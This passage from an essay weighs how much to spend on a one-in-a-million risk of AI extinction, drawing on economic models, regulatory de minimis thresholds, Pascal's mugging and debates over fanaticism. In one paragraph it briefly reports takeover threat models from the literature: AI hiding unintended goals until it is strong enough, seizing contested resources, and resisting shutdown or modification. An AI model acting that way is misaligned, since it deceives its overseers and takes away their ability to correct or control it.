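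Jones's rough formula shows how much this matters. If the elasticity stays at 0.01 even when spending is low, the first dollars do far more good than they do on his full curve. The best budget in the base case is then:

0.01 × 0.000001 × $10 million = $0.10 per person

That is $33 million for the United States, or $800 million if all 8 billion people are valued at the American figure. An elasticity of 0.01 isn't especially optimistic, since a thousandfold increase in spending would remove about 7 per cent of the risk. The formula can't hold down to zero dollars, where it would make the risk infinite. The same paper therefore supports spending either nothing or tens of millions of dollars on a one-in-a-million risk, depending on which of its two assumptions about effectiveness one uses.

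### The benefits of AI

A research grant costs money, but slowing AI down would also delay whatever good it does. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They ask how much extinction risk a planner acting on behalf of humanity would accept in return for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk.

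They find that a planner with realistic aversion to risk would pay a great deal to prevent extinction. If the risk can't be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop such AI at all. The only exception they find is if people's wellbeing can rise without limit with wealth, so that enormous wealth can make up for a chance of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a remarkable amount to lower the risk.

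Growiec and Prettner conclude that even low-probability catastrophes justify substantial investment in safety, whereas on Jones's curve the best budget is zero when the risk is 0.1 per cent. The two results are compatible because the amount a planner would pay to avoid a risk is only an upper limit on the budget.

Jones's earlier paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) studies the same trade-off. It supposes that AI would raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. According to Jones's slides from August 2025, people whose utility rises with the logarithm of consumption would accept a risk of up to 33 per cent. If extra consumption loses value more quickly as people get richer, they would accept 2 per cent at most, because they already live well and mainly want more years of life.

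If AI also cured diseases and so halved death rates, even the more cautious people in the model would accept a risk of about 25 per cent. Someone who cares only about her own survival has no reason to prefer dying of cancer to dying because of AI, so she considers only her total risk of death.

This is a serious objection to slowing AI because of a very small risk. About 60 million people die each year, so halving the death rate would prevent about 30 million deaths annually. At that rate, it would take less than three hours to prevent 8,000 deaths, the expected toll in the base case, so a one-day delay would lead to more deaths than removing the whole risk would prevent. At a 1 per cent risk of extinction, the expected toll is 80 million, which would justify a delay of more than two and a half years if the delay removed all of the risk. At 10 per cent, it would justify about 27 years.

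Nobody knows whether AI will halve death rates, and a delay may remove only part of the risk. In a survey described by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, so many evidently expect the balance to favour caution. The objection does not apply to research that makes AI safer without delaying it.

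Gans doubts there is much such research to buy. He thinks the only known way to deal with the danger from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that people won't do this because AI is worth too much to them. Shulman and Thornley's list for AI does include work that need not slow AI down, such as research on what happens inside neural networks, but they don't estimate how much risk it would remove. Lashkari argues more moderately that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, which makes it hard to treat safety spending as a separate choice, the way Jones's model does.

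### Other objections from economists

Chevalier calls Jones's main conclusion incontrovertible, given experts' forecasts, but questions his use of the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL comes from decisions about cars and workplaces, where the people who pay get most of the protection. Similarly, people who stayed at home during COVID-19 mainly protected themselves. A country that reduces the risk of extinction from AI also protects other countries, and may not be willing to pay as much for their protection.

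She uses planetary defence to check how much governments pay to save a life. She roughly estimates that, without American programmes, an asteroid would have a 2.4-in-a-million chance each year of destroying the United States or a large part of it. She guesses that the programmes have halved this risk for about $3 billion. Over ten years, that is a reduction of 12 in a million for 340 million people, or about 4,100 lives. This gives her figure of about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for someone with 30 years left to live.

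Low spending does not show that people place little value on avoiding extinction. In a 2023 poll that Chevalier cites, only 9 per cent of American adults thought NASA should do no work on asteroid defence. She suggests that the public may not press for more money because small probabilities are too hard to judge. The probability of an AI catastrophe would be even harder to judge because it is subjective. Other countries could also respond to American limits on AI by taking greater risks.

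Lashkari compares Jones's results with spending on climate change, which has more predictable trends and more concrete dangers than AI. The United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP on climate change, far below Jones's figure of 15.8 per cent for AI risk. Lashkari also asks whether a model with known probabilities suits a risk that nobody can measure. Someone who dislikes unknown odds might plan for the worst plausible probability, which would raise the budget. But people will also learn more about the danger as AI develops, and Jones's model doesn't include the option of waiting for that information.

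Gans questions the risk itself. In the argument he considers, a superintelligent AI kills people because it fears they will shut it down. He replies that people wouldn't threaten a machine so useful to them, so it would have no reason to attack. His reply addresses only one route to disaster. Shulman and Thornley describe AI systems that learn goals their developers did not intend, and may then hide those goals until they are strong enough to pursue them. Growiec and Prettner point out that a takeover requires no hostility, only a conflict over something both sides want, such as energy. Even a satisfied owner may also want to change an AI, and the AI might resist.

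All of these models assume that money spent on safety never increases the risk. One reader of the post by Impatient_Longtermist doubted this, noting that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. In Jones's simulations, spending at worst has no effect. If some of it does harm, the average return is lower than he calculates, and the best budget would be zero more often.

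### Current spending on AI safety

Published totals for AI safety are rough. Impatient_Longtermist says the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much as the whole world spent in 2024, which implies that the world spent about $100 million. At $250,000 per scholar-year, that would pay for about 400 people for a year. AI companies may spend much more internally without reporting it as safety research. Government funding has been small. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in grants from the US National Science Foundation. Chevalier noted in September 2025 that Congress and the president had maintained the 2026 budget for planetary defence while cutting spending on AI risk.

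The proposals are all much larger. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $1 billion a year for AI. In his slides, Jones calls $100 billion "straightforward to justify", and 1 per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

Whether $100 million a year is too little depends mostly on the probability. In the base case, the expected cost is $1 billion a year, so the spending must remove a tenth of each year's risk to pay for itself. Jones's rough formula puts the best total spending for the whole world at $800 million, or eight years of spending at the 2024 rate. If the risk is 1 per cent, it gives $330 billion for the United States alone, or more than 3,000 years' worth. Even if research is a hundred times less effective than the formula assumes, the American total would be $3.3 billion, or 33 years' worth.

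## Whether risks this small may be ignored

Lawyers call a risk de minimis if it is too small for a regulator to act on. Some regulators set this threshold at a lifetime risk of one in a million, which is also the risk in the base case. The threshold comes from rules about chemicals that cause cancer.

In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which bans any food additive that causes cancer in animals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then had to decide how to treat carcinogenic drugs that farmers gave to livestock. It could accept a finding that the food contained no residue of the drug, but it first had to say how sensitive the tests must be, as *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* explains. The agency reasoned that some cancer risks are too small to worry about, so a test only needed to detect residues that posed a larger risk.

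Mantel and Bryan (1961) proposed a way to estimate a safe dose from animal experiments. They defined "virtual safety" as a risk of 1 in 100 million, without deriving the number from anything. The FDA proposed the same limit in 1973. After public comment, it raised the limit to one in a million, a hundred times as much risk, and by 1979 the approach had become established, according to the National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels*.

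After a 1987 court decision, the EPA decided that an added lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 might be acceptable for the most exposed person, but that its rules should reduce the risk to one in a million for as many people as possible. In practice, it almost always requires risks to be below 1 in 10,000 and almost never requires them to be below one in a million.

Many accepted risks are larger than one in a million. The National Academies cite a 1988 study in which 70 per cent of regulated carcinogens still posed a lifetime risk above that level after regulation. The FDA has accepted 1 in 10,000 for industrial chemicals in fish, partly because removing them would be difficult and expensive. The World Health Organization used 1 in 100,000 for drinking water without explaining why. The one-in-a-million threshold has still had a large effect on spending. Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6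 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, notes that many authorities and countries use it as a standard for cleaning up hazardous waste.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive also regards a one-in-a-million risk of death as broadly acceptable, but its figure is for a single year. Over 80 years that comes to about 1 in 12,500, so the base case is one-eightieth of the British threshold.

### One exposed person and eight billion

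Most of these thresholds concern the risk to one person. EPA's rules for abandoned waste sites, for example, do not require a clean-up if the lifetime cancer risk to someone with a high but realistic exposure is below one in a million. If 1,000 people live near such a site and each faces almost that much risk, the expected toll is a thousandth of a death, worth $10,000, and a clean-up would surely cost far more. If 8 billion people face the same risk, the expected cost is $80 billion, as in the base case. The result of the test is the same in both cases because it does not depend on how many people face the risk.

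A threshold for individual risk can also make a minor problem look serious. If ten people each face a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, each person's risk is far above the threshold, but only 0.01 deaths are expected.

Regulators sometimes consider the size of the population. They have tolerated a 1 in 1,000 risk from benzene for the most exposed people when it would cause very few extra cancers in the whole population. By the same reasoning, a small individual risk can be unacceptable if it would have many victims. Kent used this reasoning to turn a risk limit for people near a nuclear waste site into a limit of 10^-15 a year for an event that would kill everyone.

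Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, makes a more general criticism. He considers an ideal official who can calculate anything instantly and wants to do as much good as possible. Let O be some outcome, such as a catastrophe, and P its probability under a given policy. The official would value the policy at:

**P × (expected welfare if O happens) + (1 − P) × (expected welfare if it does not)**

As P falls, the catastrophe counts for less, but its weight never drops suddenly to zero. Treating P as zero below some threshold will therefore sometimes lead to a worse policy, and the ideal official would have no reason to do it. Adler gets the same result for an official who cares only about people's health.

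Adler accepts that some thresholds may be useful shortcuts, since officials have limited time. Analysts also have to ignore some possibilities, because infinitely many curves could describe how a chemical's dose affects the risk of cancer. But he says nobody has worked out how to tell good shortcuts from bad ones. A fixed threshold might also restrain officials who would misuse their discretion, but people can dispute whether a risk is above or below it.

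Ignoring a risk this small without analyzing it saves very little in the base case, because a few months of analysis cost almost nothing compared with $80 billion. It makes more sense for hazards that nobody has examined yet, because an agency that had to investigate every conceivable one-in-a-million catastrophe would have no time for anything else.

### The case for ignoring small probabilities

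Some philosophers and mathematicians think that anyone may ignore a small enough probability. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) traces the idea to the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised a puzzle now known as the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Each possible length of game adds half a ducat to the average prize, so the average is infinite, but few people would pay much to play.

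Bernoulli's solution was to treat very unlikely results as impossible. He suggested ignoring runs of more than five tosses, according to *People neglect small probability events*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post also describes an experiment in which people valued versions of the game about equally once the extra prizes had a probability below 1 in 16. The economist Robin Hanson suspected that participants were limiting how many possibilities they had to consider. A threshold of 1 in 16 would be terrible for public policy, because it would dismiss a 3 per cent chance of human extinction.

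The French naturalist Buffon set his threshold at 1 in 10,000. He took this to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people usually ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day, because people don't worry about that difference.

Buffon's reason is weaker than it looks, because a man who faces a 1-in-10,000 risk of death every day has a 3.6 per cent chance of dying within a year. He may be right not to think about the risk each day, but he should still prepare for it, for example by writing a will.

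The modern argument for a threshold usually starts from Pascal's mugging, which Bostrom published in 2009, drawing on earlier discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. A stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises him a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal is almost certain the man is lying. But if he thinks there is even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the promise is true, his expected gain is 1,000 happy days, which is worth far more to him than ten livres. If he lowers his estimate, the mugger can promise more. As long as Pascal's estimate is above zero and the value of happy days has no limit, some promise will be large enough to make him pay.

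Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Otherwise, he argues, they will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. He thinks the threshold is partly a personal matter, although a threshold of 1 in 2 would be irrational. Kosonen reports that his own is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he would treat 50 tails in a row as impossible. (Posner's lower value of a life for tiny risks is a milder version of the same idea.)

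| Threshold | Probability | Base case compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times smaller |
| EPA, upper end | 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime | 100 times smaller |
| Health and Safety Executive | 1 in a million a year | 80 times smaller |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | 7 times smaller |
| FDA and EPA, lower end | 1 in a million over a lifetime | Equal |
| Mantel and Bryan | 1 in 100 million over a lifetime | 100 times larger |
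| Monton | 1 in 2 quadrillion | 2 billion times larger |

So Buffon and Condorcet would ignore the base case, but Monton would not. Buffon and Condorcet also derived their thresholds from the risk of dying in a single day. The base case's risk per day is only about 1 in 29 billion, which is also below Mantel and Bryan's figure but still far above Monton's.

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that when each decision is considered as part of a long series, all but the most risk-averse people would want to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. This is convincing for road safety, where a government makes many decisions and the number of deaths ends up close to the average. It is less convincing for extinction, because even after 100 decisions about separate one-in-a-million catastrophes, there is a 99.99 per cent chance that none of them would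 have happened even without action.

### Dividing outcomes and adding risks

A threshold needs a rule for what counts as one outcome. Kosonen points out that extinction by asteroid between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon is much less likely than extinction by asteroid this century. The 80 years of the base case contain about 2.5 billion seconds. If extinction in each second counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of about 1 in 2.5 quadrillion, which is just below Monton's threshold. Someone who ignores all of these outcomes has ignored the entire one-in-a-million risk. With short enough intervals, they would ignore a 10 per cent risk in the same way.

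Kosonen considers a rule that avoids this problem by ranking the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignoring the extremes at both ends, up to the threshold probability. Dividing extinction into seconds does not change its place in the ranking. If the death of everyone is the worst outcome, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 still ignores the base case. But Kosonen thinks that a future full of suffering could be worse than extinction and is likely enough to fill the ignored part at the bottom of the ranking. The rule would then count extinction however unlikely it was.

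Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* proposes choosing which risks to ignore by how abnormal they would be, instead of by how probable they are. On that view, an asteroid impact might be harder to ignore than an equally unlikely strangelet disaster, since asteroids are known to hit planets.

Ignored risks can also add up. Suppose there are 10,000 independent hazards, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Someone who applied Condorcet's threshold would ignore each of them, although together they have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction and an expected toll of 80 million deaths.

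The same thing can happen when a risk is spread across people instead of hazards. If a machine is going to kill one person chosen at random from ten million, each person's risk is below one in a million, but somebody is certain to die. In *Against the de minimis principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that any threshold will either lead people to ignore risks they shouldn't, such as a sure death, or be impossible for ordinary people with limited information to apply.

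Monton argues that a person facing repeated risks should judge similar choices together, and not ignore a risk if the total probability is above the threshold. This resolves the case of Buffon's 56-year-old. The rule is harder to apply to catastrophes, because somebody has to decide whether the risks from an asteroid, an engineered virus and a particle collider are similar enough to add together.

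*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) lists other problems with ignoring small probabilities. Someone who ignores a possibility becomes indifferent to how unlikely it is and how bad it would be. Under Buffon's threshold, a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies counts as no worse than a one-in-a-trillion chance that one person does. Someone who applied the threshold would also refuse to pay a cent for a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 billion, even though the ticket is worth $1,000 on average.

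### The cost of rejecting tiny chances

In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit is always better than a smaller benefit for certain. One argument for it, which Kosonen calls the continuum argument, proceeds in small steps. Most people would prefer a 99 per cent chance of saving 100 lives to saving one life for certain, and would presumably prefer a 98 per cent chance of saving 10,000 lives to that. If each step lowers the probability by a hundredth of its value and multiplies the number of lives by 100, the probability falls below one in a million after 1,375 steps. Anyone who prefers the one certain life to the final gamble has to reject at least one step, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

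The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022 by showing what follows from rejecting it. Suppose that a woman ignores anything less likely than one in a million. Given a choice between saving one life for certain and a 0.5-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion lives, she saves the one life. She then learns that in a distant galaxy there is already a separate 0.6-in-a-million chance that a trillion lives will be saved. If she gambles, the chance that a trillion lives are saved somewhere is about 1.1 in a million. That is above her threshold, so her rule now tells her to gamble, although nothing she does affects the other galaxy.

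According to Kosonen, Wilkinson shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either accept that distant events can matter in this strange way, or sometimes reject an option that gives a better chance of good results at every level. This is a serious drawback, but fanatics may face it too. Kosonen cites a proof by Jeffrey Russell that, under one further assumption, the two principles behind Wilkinson's argument contradict each other once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. Kosonen also says that people who ignore small probabilities are vulnerable to a "money pump", a series of choices that each look reasonable but together guarantee a loss.

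Another way to avoid fanaticism is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. Pascal could then refuse to pay, because the mugger's promises would eventually stop getting more valuable. Kosonen finds this implausible in ethics because it implies that saving some very large number of people for certain is better than an almost certain chance of saving any larger number, no matter how much larger.

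### Whether the base case is a Pascalian gamble

The base case counts only the 8 billion people now alive, so an advocate can't make up for a lower probability by claiming that more lives are at stake. At one in a billion the expected cost is $80 million, and at Monton's threshold it is about $40 for the whole world. Adopting that threshold therefore makes almost no difference to a person who cares only about people alive today.

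Counting future generations makes a large difference. If extinction would prevent 10^17 future lives, as Kent estimated, a risk at Monton's threshold has an expected toll of 50 lives, worth $500 million. If humanity could settle other planets, the expected toll would be much higher, and the argument would begin to resemble the mugger's.

People also wear seat belts, though a belt removes only a small risk on any one trip. If a belt halves a driver's risk of death, wearing one for 370 miles removes roughly one micromort. But drivers make thousands of trips and usually decide just once to wear a belt on all of them, so they may be responding to the much larger risk over a lifetime. Seat belt use is therefore better evidence that people care about small risks that add up than that they care about a single one-in-a-million risk.

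Pascal also has no reason to believe the mugger's story. *People neglect small probability events* quotes the charity evaluator GiveWell making a similar complaint in an interview with the Singularity Institute, which worked on risks from AI. Some people had told GiveWell that the institute deserved support even if its chance of success was infinitesimal. GiveWell called this argument a Pascal's mugging and said a project also had to be credible and have a workable approach.

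Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, disliked the small-probability argument too. In a comment on the post, he said he kept telling colleagues not to answer "AI risks are small" with the argument that a small probability was still worth addressing. He thought that reply sounded weak and looked like an attempt to avoid debating the probability. He put the probability at no less than 5 per cent.

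In the base case, the catastrophe has limited stakes and a probability within the range that regulators already deal with, so it is not a Pascalian gamble. The case for paying a particular scholar is closer to a Pascalian gamble, because the chance that this person's work prevents the catastrophe is much smaller.

### One scholar or the whole field

At the break-even share of 1/320,000, one scholar's year of work has about a 3-in-a-trillion chance of preventing the catastrophe. A 40-year career at the same rate costs $10 million and has a 1-in-8-billion chance of saving 8 billion people. On average that saves one life, though the scholar will almost certainly save no one.

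Kosonen makes similar estimates for a $10,000 donation. For AI, the calculation assumes a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction within 100 years, and that $1 billion of safety work would remove a hundredth of it:

0.001 × 0.01 × ($10,000 / $1 billion) = 1 in 10 billion

| Use of $10,000 | Chance of preventing the catastrophe | Expected lives saved among 8 billion people |
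|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |
| Base case, at the break-even share | 1 in 8 trillion | 0.001 |
| Preventing pandemics | 1 in 50 trillion | 0.0002 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 0.0000002 |

Only the asteroid donation is below Monton's threshold. All four are far below the thresholds that regulators use.

Voting raises the same problem. Suppose one vote has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding an American election, and the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 330 million people. The vote is then worth $3,300 to the country on average, which is a good reason to spend an hour at the polling station. A voter who ignores 1-in-10-million chances loses that reason. If everyone ignored them, nobody would vote to affect the result, even though voters together decide it.

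Kosonen gives a more drastic example, in which an asteroid is heading for the Earth and 5 million separate defence systems could each try to stop it, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. If all of them try, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99 per cent. If every operator follows the rule of ignoring one-in-a-million chances to avoid the small cost of trying, everyone dies, which is a disaster by the operators' own standards.

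This is a good reason to apply a threshold to the field's chance of success instead of one scholar's. If an institute with 1,000 employees has a chance of success worth taking seriously, that chance should still be taken seriously when the same people do the same work independently.

The opposite view is that a donor controls only her own money. Most of what the field achieves would happen without her, and a useless project does not become useful because it belongs to a successful field. Kosonen also notes that it is unclear whose choices belong together, or how anyone could know how many others face similar choices. Both views have some truth. A funder can use the field's chance of success to decide whether the problem is too unlikely to consider, but still has to ask what one more scholar would add.

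Voters together are certain to decide an election, but combining people's efforts does not always raise the chance of success. If a million people pay Pascal's mugger, their chance of a reward is no better than one person's, because either he has magical powers or he does not. Similarly, all the research on the base case together has at most a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe, because that is the chance that there will be a catastrophe to prevent.

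Whether we use the scholar's chance or the field's therefore matters only if the threshold below which chances may be ignored lies between about 3 in a trillion and one in a million. Buffon's threshold is higher, so he would ignore both, and Monton's is lower, so he would ignore neither. At Mantel and Bryan's threshold of 1 in 100 million, the field's chance would count if the field removed more than 1 per cent of the risk, but a single scholar's chance at the break-even share would not.
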